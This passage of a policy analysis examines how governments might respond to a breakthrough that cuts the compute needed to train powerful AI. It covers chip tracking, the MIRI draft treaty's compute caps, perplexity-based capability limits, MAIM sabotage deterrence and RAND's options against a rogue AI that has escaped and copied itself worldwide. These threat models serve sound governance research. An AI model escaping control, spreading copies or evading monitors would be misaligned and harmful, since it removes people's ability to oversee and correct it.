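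Nvidia has already built a tool for locating its chips, which Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described as an optional software update. The tool, available first for Blackwell chips, combines a chip's signed identity with the delay of its signals to Nvidia's servers (Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips must use the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their chips for American audits. Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

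The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is under 1% of the installed base. It reports where the chips are but cannot limit or stop them. Still, a government could build on it, because a company that already reports its chips every day would be much easier to bring under stricter rules in an emergency.

### Running a leaked model

The controls discussed so far concern training. If the first model built with the breakthrough leaks, the government also has to worry about the much smaller machines that can run it. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers. If training it took 10²⁶ FLOP, only 40 to 200 of the smaller and Chinese owners could repeat the training in six months, but by the same rough method, 16,000 to 78,000 of them could run the model. An inspection threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would have caught the training but would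 miss nearly all the owners who could run the model.

Limits on chip speed also help less against a leaked model. Cutting a chip to 1% of its speed would ruin a training run and greatly slow a team of AI agents working for months, but a person who wanted a single dangerous answer could wait a few hours for it.

Barnett describes two ways to control how models are run. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or they could check that chips run only approved models. The second is technically simpler, because a chip could compare a fingerprint of the model's weights with a list of approved ones. But any small change to a model produces a new fingerprint, so the list would also block hospitals and firms from running approved models they had adjusted for their own use. Cloud companies could apply such a list fairly soon, but owners of private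 servers would first have to accept new firmware.

If governments could not trust any monitoring, Barnett proposes as a last resort that states switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. States would lose the economic benefit of AI models that nobody considers dangerous, and the measure would work only for chips the inspectors had already found.

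## A lower worldwide cap on computing power

National chip rules don't cover hardware in other countries, so a government facing a method that needs little compute would want an agreement that covers hardware worldwide. If the method needs a thousandth of the usual compute, the obvious response is to lower the permitted amount everywhere by the same factor. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed plan for a worldwide cap, and its limits are far lower than the thresholds in American or European law.

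### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must give the treaty's technical body access to its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Governments could not recall the powerful models that already exist, because many have published weights. The draft therefore lets people keep running those models but bans anyone from training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

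Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they settled on a FLOP limit because developers can estimate FLOP before a training run, while nobody can reliably predict the resulting model's abilities. They set the ban's threshold slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, to leave some room for better methods.

The European Union's threshold is ten times higher than the draft's ban, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's is 100 times higher, at 10²⁶. About 30 models had passed the EU's figure by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Both laws use the threshold only to decide which developers have extra duties, such as reporting incidents, and neither stops anyone from training a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using thresholds this way, as a filter that picks out models for closer study. If regulators set a filter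 too high, they miss some models they should have examined, whereas a ban set too high lets somebody legally train the model they fear.

Inspectors cannot see FLOP from outside a building, so the draft also limits hardware. Within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, governments must move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a site they have declared to the technical body. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them, or work on the same job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

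The limit of 16 H100s is based on how long a run takes. Sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner who stayed under the limit could easily hide a run that should be monitored but would probably give up on a banned one. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers can also spread one run over several small sites. A limit on cluster size therefore has to come with tracking of the chips themselves.

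### What a breakthrough does to the numbers

The two-year margin shrinks as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years, and governments have to cut both the FLOP limits and the cluster limit 27-fold to keep the same protection. The cluster limit would then be 16 ÷ 27, or about 0.6 H100-equivalents. An RTX 5090 gaming card counts as roughly 0.42, so someone could keep one at home but not two. A year later the limit would be 0.2, and even one card would exceed it. If methods improved 60-fold a year, governments would have to make the 27-fold cut in under ten months.

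Scher and colleagues accept that the technical body might have to lower the limit to eight H100-equivalents. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, halving the limit makes up for less than eight months of progress.

A 1,000-fold breakthrough would require a limit of 0.016 H100-equivalents on the day of the discovery. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so most home computers would have about 6 to 20 times the computing power allowed. Even the RTX 4060, a cheap graphics card, would be at nearly four times the limit. The ban on training would have to start at 10²¹ FLOP, an amount of computation that one RTX 5090 graphics card can do in four weeks.

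The next table shows what would happen if governments left the thresholds where they are.

| Compute a model needs today | After a 1,000-fold saving | California | EU | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² | Below threshold | Below threshold | At the edge of monitoring |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²³ | Below threshold | Below threshold | Monitored |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ | Below threshold | Below threshold | At the edge of the ban |
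| 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁵ | Below threshold | At the threshold | Banned |

The draft has the most room to spare, but part of that margin would be hard to enforce. A run of 10²³ FLOP would legally need approval, yet someone could finish it in 73 days in an undeclared room with 16 H100s, which the cluster rule allows.

Scher and colleagues recognise the problem, writing that if progress were exactly threefold a year, there would be plenty of signs that the agreement was becoming unstable, whereas a major innovation might come with little warning. They also admit that the agreement "would not be robust to" the success of alternatives to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind current AI. The draft relies on its ban on research for these cases, since no FLOP limit could address them.

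### Finding the clusters

Governments can only enforce a cap on clusters they can find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose a threshold of 16 partly because anything lower would be even less practical.

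The table combines these judgements with the draft's timetable for registering clusters. The last column gives a rough guess of which owners each lower cap would add to the list.

| Cap on unmonitored clusters (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time for a cluster of this size to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Owners newly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | The companies with the largest models |
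| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | Smaller cloud companies, some national supercomputers |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | AI start-ups, large drug and car makers |
| 100 | Day 100 | 4 months | Big universities, hospital groups, many mid-sized firms |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Single university laboratories, small firms |
| 1 | Never | 32 years | Individual researchers, film studios, engineering offices |

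The treaty's articles give governments 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into a declared site, but an appendix expects them to need two years to register the clusters of between 16 and 100. In two years, a hidden cluster of just under 100 H100s could complete six banned 10²⁴ runs, at about four months each. The two-year estimate is more believable, because the evidence for small clusters is mostly sales records and informants. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China, and those have no accurate sales records.

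Another option is a formal rule that clusters be registered in stages, starting with the largest. Inspectors could then learn on the easy cases, but states would have longer to hide their smaller clusters.

### What the world would give up

Even if the cap were lowered to about 1,000 chips, few organisations would have to deal with inspectors. The main loss would be the models that nobody would be allowed to train. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI abilities and be costly for industry and financial markets. People could keep using the models that exist when the treaty starts, but doctors and scientists would have to wait for any better ones, possibly for decades.

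Lower caps cover owners who have nothing to do with advanced AI. The draft lets them keep their property. A hospital with 40 H100s would move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. It would lose some privacy and speed, and might have to change how it handles patients' records. A large data centre could stay in place, and inspectors would visit.

A cap low enough for a 1,000-fold breakthrough would restrict ordinary science. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its developers a share of a Nobel prize, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, three times the lowered cap. The technical body could grant exemptions, and the draft suggests medical technology and self-driving vehicles as candidates. But monitoring would have to start at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a 5090 does in under seven hours. University students would need American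 and Chinese inspectors to sign off on their coursework, and the technical body would receive far more applications than it could read.

### Who would have to agree

An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, governs the draft treaty and acts only when all members agree. Other countries could join the treaty without joining the Council. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign as a state, might accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear plants.

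Scher and colleagues think the two powers could bring in nearly everyone else, partly because only members could buy AI chips. That gives countries a strong reason to join while they need new chips every year to keep up. After a breakthrough, a country that already had a few hundred chips would lose little by staying out, and dozens of countries have that many.

Negotiations are also slow. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to agree on START I, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They signed it in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. If governments started such talks only after a discovery, they could not expect to finish before others had the method.

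If the treaty were already in force, the head of its technical body could change the FLOP limits, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A country that had learned the new method by then might prefer to let it lapse, and either the United States or China could block approval alone. Every member would also infer from a sudden 1,000-fold cut that somebody had found a way to train with 1,000 times less compute.

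### What inspection would involve

Inspectors would stay at declared sites permanently or leave cameras and sensors there. They would measure power use and network traffic and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Monitoring features on the chips could take over some of these tasks later. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

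The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A treaty covering only clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would involve a comparable number of sites or fewer. Lowering the limit to 16 would add smaller owners, who could have up to 250,000 clusters outside China alone. The draft lets the technical body require countries to move their chips to fewer sites, which would make monitoring practical, but someone would have to find the chips first.

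The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year. That may be enough if the suspected sites are a few dozen warehouses with unexplained power lines, but it is very few if every university department with two servers is a possible site.

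The voting rule has a more serious flaw. The Council has to approve each challenge inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, though no country has ever requested one. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both powers run their own intelligence operations and by requiring the technical body to give them everything it learns. Each would still have to decide what to do about a suspected site it could not enter.

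### Whether a cap would delay the discovery

Researchers need compute for experiments, so a cap adopted in advance might delay a breakthrough. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each improvement, Barnett read the original paper, added up the FLOP for every model its researchers had trained, and noted the combined speed of their chips. Barnett then counted how many of the improvements would have fitted under various caps.

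A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 improvements, and so would a cap of eight H100s, half the draft treaty's limit. Nine of the improvements used almost no FLOP because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers did not have to train a model to see whether it still worked. Some of these nine did need a lot of hardware. The work on ZeRO, a way of spreading a model across the memory of many chips, used as much computing speed as 50 H100s.

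The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. An RTX 5090 could perform that many operations in just over a day. Under the draft treaty, a group with 16 H100s could repeat the experiments 250 times in one week without asking for permission.

Even if a cap stopped half of all improvements, it might not stop the most valuable ones. The transformer, the most valuable in the list, would have been possible under almost any cap. If all improvements were equally valuable, stopping half of them would slow yearly progress from threefold to the square root of three, or about 1.7-fold, and the 27-fold saving would take six years instead of three. That delay would be useful, but improvements are far from equally valuable.

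The study could understate or overstate how much a cap would restrict research. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the totals leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. The study also excludes reinforcement learning and everything private companies have kept secret. A cap would therefore probably restrict more than the totals suggest. But researchers under a cap could run their chips for longer, stop unpromising experiments sooner, or turn to methods that suit small machines. Barnett considers this last response plausible, and it is awkward for supporters of a cap because it would direct more effort toward finding a compute-cheap method.

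The compute used per improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding improvements that used negligible FLOP. The speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year, while the speed a dollar could buy grew only 1.3-fold. If the trends continue to 2028, the median improvement will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might begin to slow research. But researchers with large budgets tend to use them, so the trend is better evidence of how much compute they used than of how much they needed.

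Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically unless they are very tight, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions on research. The discovery Byrnes expects would be even harder to delay, because only a cap below the computing power of one gaming card would hinder it.

### Limiting ability instead

Since a compute cap goes out of date whenever methods improve, some AI companies have proposed limiting models' abilities directly. Such a limit would apply equally to models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP.

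On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. They would set the limits using perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki had proposed. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

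That complaint about the post is fair, but Pachocki had been more specific a week earlier. He expected further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.70. He suggested that developers commit to stopping at a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. Outsiders could at least tell whether a company had kept to such a rule.

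Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He shares the aim and offered to collaborate on measures, but sees three drawbacks in using prediction error as a limit: it leaves out much of what makes models capable, developers can game it, and a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. These drawbacks are connected, because a company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and get the remaining ability from reinforcement learning.

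The score also depends on how a developer splits text into the units that its model predicts. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more units per word than OpenAI, which lowers its error per unit. Suppose two equally good models have a total error of 1.2 on an average word. If one developer splits that word into 1.5 units and the other into two, their scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second developer. Measuring the error per character would fix this. All the companies would also have to use the same test text, which none of them could have trained on.

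Someone also has to check the scores. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. Such evaluators could confirm a loss figure, and might also notice a training run that got far more out of its compute than expected.

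### Which limits would survive

If a method still needed at least 1,000 H100-equivalents after a 1,000-fold saving, governments could enforce a lower compute cap at most of the sites that matter, though the smallest of them might escape notice. A limit on the model's abilities would work better inside those sites. If inspectors did not recognise the new method and approved a run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP, the run would be legal under the FLOP limit but would produce a model matching one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. An ability limit would require the developer to stop partway. The developer would have to measure the model almost continuously, because a run that used to take 90 days would take about two hours on the same hardware.

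At server scale, a compute cap and an ability limit would both bind cloud companies, listed firms and universities, which have reputations and auditors. Neither would stop a group with 16 chips in an undeclared room. A government would want both limits, because the ability limit would not need to be renegotiated after the discovery and the compute cap would give the police something they can find and count.

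Neither a lower compute cap nor a limit on a model's measured abilities would work if people could train the model on a desktop computer. Officials could lower the cap to a fraction of a gaming card's computing power, but the cards' owners would carry on as before. Someone training at home would also have no reason to measure the model's abilities, let alone stop at a limit. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, might not apply, because a brain-like algorithm that learned from video or by acting in a simulated world might never predict text. Officials would then need to test what the system could do, and they could test it only after somebody had trained it and agreed to hand it over.

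Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also proposed on 30 November that governments agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These principles contain no number that could go out of date and are broad enough to apply to a model of any size. But they would apply only through whatever laws each country passed, and would do little against someone acting in secret.

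The disclosure part could help most with a compute-cheap breakthrough if the negotiators made it more specific. They could require each member to tell the others when its evaluators confirm a large saving in training compute, say 100-fold, even if no accident has happened. The members would then learn of the method while few people had it, but the disclosure would also give 20 governments a reason to look for it.

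## Sabotage and the threat of it

A government that cannot get a treaty in time could threaten to sabotage its rival's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known plan of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The plan assumes that a dangerous project is too large to hide or protect, which would no longer be true if the project needed only a few servers.

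### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no major power could let a rival become the only owner of superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate every other country. They expect states to disable a threatening project before it succeeds, and they think fear of this will make each side hold back.

Their clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even a tenfold speed-up overall would fit a decade of progress into a year. In a post quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Hendrycks says that a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

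The possible attacks form a ladder. The mildest come first, which gives the target chances to back down:

1. spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. physical strikes on the same sites
5. attacks on many data centres at once, and threats against things unrelated to AI

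Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage fairly easy. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground takes three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. At most companies, a spy needs only one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone to get in. Training runs are also unpredictable, so a developer may mistake sabotage for bad luck. To keep projects vulnerable, states would agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.

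The threat of sabotage is meant to deter governments that weigh consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on tracking AI chips to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, but a breakthrough that greatly reduced the compute needed to build such AI would undermine that approach.

### Seven conditions at three scales

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from an action by making the expected result worse for them. A threat of denial makes the action likely to fail, while a threat of punishment would leave the rival worse off even if the action succeeded. MIRI lists seven conditions that a deterrent has to meet. The table applies them to each scale of hardware.

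| Condition | Data-centre scale | Server scale | Desktop scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Holds if the line is a number of chips | Fails unless the line covers ordinary university clusters | Fails unless the line covers single gaming cards |
| The threatening state can monitor the line | Yes for the largest sites, doubtful near 1,000 chips | Only through spies, informants and cloud records | No |
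| It can state the line clearly | Yes, as a number of chips | A low number is clear, but describing the method gives it away | Only by describing the method |
| It is able to carry out the threat | It can delay a project | It can destroy a site it has found, but the owner can soon replace the servers | No, there are too many machines |
| It is willing to | Doubtful, because the target may retaliate | Less likely, since the sites include universities and hospitals | Not believable, since the targets are homes |
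| The cost to the rival exceeds the gain | Uncertain, because the prize is enormous | Only if the threat goes far beyond the servers | Only if the threat goes far beyond the computer |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Probably, for governments and large companies | Not all of the thousands of possible owners | Not all of the millions of possible owners |

The plan has weak points even when the target is a data centre. MIRI notes that developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one, and that the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

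After a breakthrough, partial damage would do little to stop a rival from training a model. Suppose a rival owns 100,000 H100s and an attack destroys 99% of them. If training a model takes 10,000 chips for six months, the remaining 1,000 would need five years. If it takes 19 chips for six months, the same 1,000 could train 52 models at once. Someone who loses 16 H100s can also replace them for about $500,000 and set up the new ones in another building.

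A rival would have little time to react. A run that takes 19 H100s six months would take 10,000 H100s about eight hours if the work divides well. In that time the rival's spies would have to notice the run, convince their leaders and get an attack under way, because the finished model could be on a portable drive by the next morning.

The threatened government must also be able to show that it has stopped. Let G be what it gains from a secret project and C the cost of the punishment. Let q be the chance that it suffers the punishment if it cheats, and f the chance that it suffers the punishment anyway, through a mistake, if it obeys. Obeying is the better choice only when

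(q − f) × C > G

If rivals punish 90% of cheats and 5% of honest governments, the punishment must be about 1.2 times the gain from cheating to deter it. If they punish 30% and 20%, it must be ten times the gain. If they cannot tell cheats from honest governments at all, no punishment is large enough. Chinese companies own about a million H100-equivalents, so China would have to account for more than 99.998% of them to prove that nobody was using 19 for a forbidden run.

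MIRI proposes setting the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would make monitoring easier before a discovery but would come too late after one, because the chips already sold would be enough to exploit it.

### Objections that don't depend on scale

Some criticisms of MAIM would apply even if AI always needed giant data centres. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, visible attacks and reliable retaliation. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are uncertain. A nuclear launch is obvious, but AI research becomes automated gradually, and a rival can always take one more small step. OpenAI has already put 10,000 agents to work on a mathematics problem about fluid flow, and an outside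 observer could not easily tell whether that many agents were working on such a problem or on better AI.

Wildeford and Delaney also point out that most governments see training a model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. The target could also deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. America's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would be taking a grave risk even on the ladder's third step. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MIRI adds that a delay matters little compared with the prospect of world domination, so countries would have to threaten punishment as well as delay, which would raise the risk of war.

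Other criticisms of MAIM become much stronger if a breakthrough needs little compute. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) objects that MAIM relies too heavily on chips, compute and data centres as signs of progress. New algorithms, network designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much, and satellites can't detect them. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in two administrations. R1 came from a company whose data centres were known, so a method found by a handful of people with one server would be much harder for an intelligence agency to detect.

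### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that frightened states would spy on and sabotage each other, and that some might start a preventive war. In their view, an agreed escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections would make this less chaotic.

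They consider most comparisons with nuclear deterrence irrelevant, because MAIM relies on attacking a project before it succeeds. An attacker therefore does not need a secure means of retaliation, and the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out an attack. They also deny that red lines must be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. The threat would force even a state determined to build superintelligence to spend money on protection, which would reveal its intentions.

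Much of this holds at any scale. A breakthrough would make governments more afraid of each other, with or without a doctrine, and vague threats can influence a government that has something to lose. But Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that sabotage is feasible is based on today's projects, which need billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground and depend on fragile chip supplies. Nineteen H100s, with their share of cooling, draw about 27 kilowatts and would fit in a basement. Blocking chip supplies would not affect someone who already has the chips.

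The remaining weakness is lax security at AI companies, which could let a spy learn of the method early. The estimate that a recursion would take months to years might still hold if research, rather than training, is the slow part. But Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years implies that the research would be fast, since 10,000 agents working at human speed would finish even 30 person-years of work in about a day.

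The original MAIM proposal only briefly discusses AI that needs less compute. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that in "the far future" AI inspectors could help by examining code on site and reporting only whether a project obeys the rules. Arnold objects that a plan should not rely on tools that do not exist. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, apparently from someone who worked on the original proposal, suggests that states could agree to keep their compute centralised even when projects no longer need it. At server scale, that would mean moving ordinary university clusters into inspected sites, which would require the kind of treaty that MAIM was meant to avoid.

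### Punishing a whole country

A state that cannot destroy the project could threaten the government of the country where the project is. It might cut off trade, block chip sales or attack power stations. That government would then have a reason to search its own territory for the project, which its police can do far better than a foreign air force.

This kind of pressure has sometimes made a government give up individuals. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, and Libya handed over the two suspects for trial in 1999. Seven years would be far too slow if others might find the method within months. Libya's case was also easier because the government knew where the two men were.

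Punishing a government could work at data-centre scale, and at server scale if the government has a register of clusters. At desktop scale, the government might be unable to find the people responsible, so punishing it would not stop them. A state with nuclear weapons could also threaten to retaliate in kind, so smaller states are the most likely targets, even if the method was found elsewhere.

### Stealing the method

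A rival could steal the method instead of destroying the project. Hendrycks and colleagues list the theft of weights as a form of sabotage, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Theft carries less risk of war than a missile strike, and it narrows the gap between the two countries that led the rival to threaten the project.

A method that needs little compute would be an attractive target for theft, because the file might be small enough to send in one message and the thief's country could use it on chips it already has. But stealing the method would not stop anyone else from using it. The theft would also add a second group of people who could leak the method, and if the thief were caught, everyone else would have confirmation that the method is worth having. Two governments that both held it might want to keep it from the rest of the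 world, but neither could check how many people the other had told.

### Attacks on scientists

Governments have also targeted scientists. In December 1944 the United States sent an agent, Moe Berg, to a lecture by Werner Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol and orders to shoot him if he seemed close to building an atomic bomb. Berg correctly judged that Heisenberg was not. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, calls such plots "products of desperation", which governments turn to when they see no military or diplomatic way to remove a grave threat.

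Iran's nuclear programme is the best-documented recent case of attacks on scientists. Attackers killed ten of its scientists between 2007 and June 2025, according to Millennium Post's *Nuclear scientists have long been targets in covert ops*. Jordan and Whitlark's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* counts at least 14 more killed by Israel in the operation it began on 13 June 2025. Daily Alert's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the Iran War* (2025) reports that Israel also warned a much larger group on social media that they, and potentially their families, would die if they worked on nuclear weapons.

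People disagree about how much the killings achieved. Israel's ambassador to France told the Associated Press that they had set the programme back "by quite a number of years", while Britain's foreign secretary said that strikes could not destroy Iran's knowledge (both quoted in Millennium Post's *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in attack on Iran’s nuclear know-how*). *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that early intelligence assessments of the whole campaign suggested a delay of only months. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in the same fortnight, so nobody can separate the effect of the killings from that of the bombs.

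The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* makes the best argument that killing scientists works. It argues that in a very secretive programme, only a few people probably knew how all the parts fitted together, and that knowledge can be lost. Jordan and Whitlark, in research publicised by Georgia Tech, find that killing scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make a country want the weapon more.

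The attackers also lost track of the material they were worried about. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching* (2026) reports that after a second round of strikes, the programme's factories were badly damaged, but more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten to twelve weapons, was underground with no international inspectors to account for it.

A similar campaign against AI researchers would probably achieve less. Iran still needed centrifuges and uranium after it lost its scientists, whereas anyone with a copy of the code can run a training method. Other teams might be months from finding the method themselves, and they would learn from the killings that it was important. Researchers who feared being killed for a secret would also have a reason to publish it, because killing them would then achieve nothing. Killing civilian scientists in peacetime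 is unlawful. If training needed only a desktop computer, there would also be thousands of possible targets or more.

Criminal charges and financial sanctions are lawful ways to pressure individuals, but they work poorly across borders. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial.

### AI that is already running loose

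Sabotage might also come too late, after an AI has escaped and copied itself around the world. In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three extreme responses that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Metal walls would still cut the pulse's strength about tenfold. The pulses could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack on them.

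Governments could also shut down the internet. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all 13 servers went down, most name lookups would probably fail within about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, some 600 undersea cables, and many private links and satellites. A shutdown would at best contain the AI without removing it.

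Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though they remain speculative. Some would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while others would find the AI and delete it. These tools might also escape control. Vermeer suggests that the tools built to delete the rogue AI could win because they would have whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computers wherever it could. That advantage would shrink if the AI ran well on a single gaming card. A shutdown also would not stop someone from training a new copy at home from files already saved. Vermeer concludes that current tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that prevention and advance planning with other countries matter more.

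### Striking on suspicion

A government that cannot see its rival's project has to decide how to act on rumours. The earlier comparison of acting and waiting needs one more factor here, s, the chance that an attack would stop the project. If p is again the probability that the report is true, D the harm of waiting and R the harm of the attack, including retaliation, attacking is the better choice when

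p × s × D > R

Suppose the attacker thinks that domination by the rival would be 20 times as bad as the attack. If the attack has a 90% chance of success, a 6% suspicion is enough to justify it, so a single defector's story might start a war. If the chance of success is 5%, as it might be against a few hidden servers, the attack isn't justified even when the attacker is certain.

The danger is greatest when a government cannot see a project but believes it could destroy the project anyway. Leaders used to AI depending on a few giant data centres might believe this long after it had stopped being true. To improve their chance of success, they could also attack more targets, such as every data centre, power station or laboratory in the country, which would greatly increase the risk of a wider war.

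In Arnold's account, each side has a reason to attack first because it knows the other might attack on weak evidence. Spying makes this worse, because a rival cannot tell whether the spy wants to check on the project or steal it, and either side may spread false information about its progress. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Iraq shows how hard it is for an accused government to prove that it does not have a weapon. It destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, partly in secret and without records good enough to convince inspectors. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded over stockpiles that no longer existed. A training run would be even harder to rule out because, unlike chemical weapons, it needs no factory and leaves no traces in the soil.

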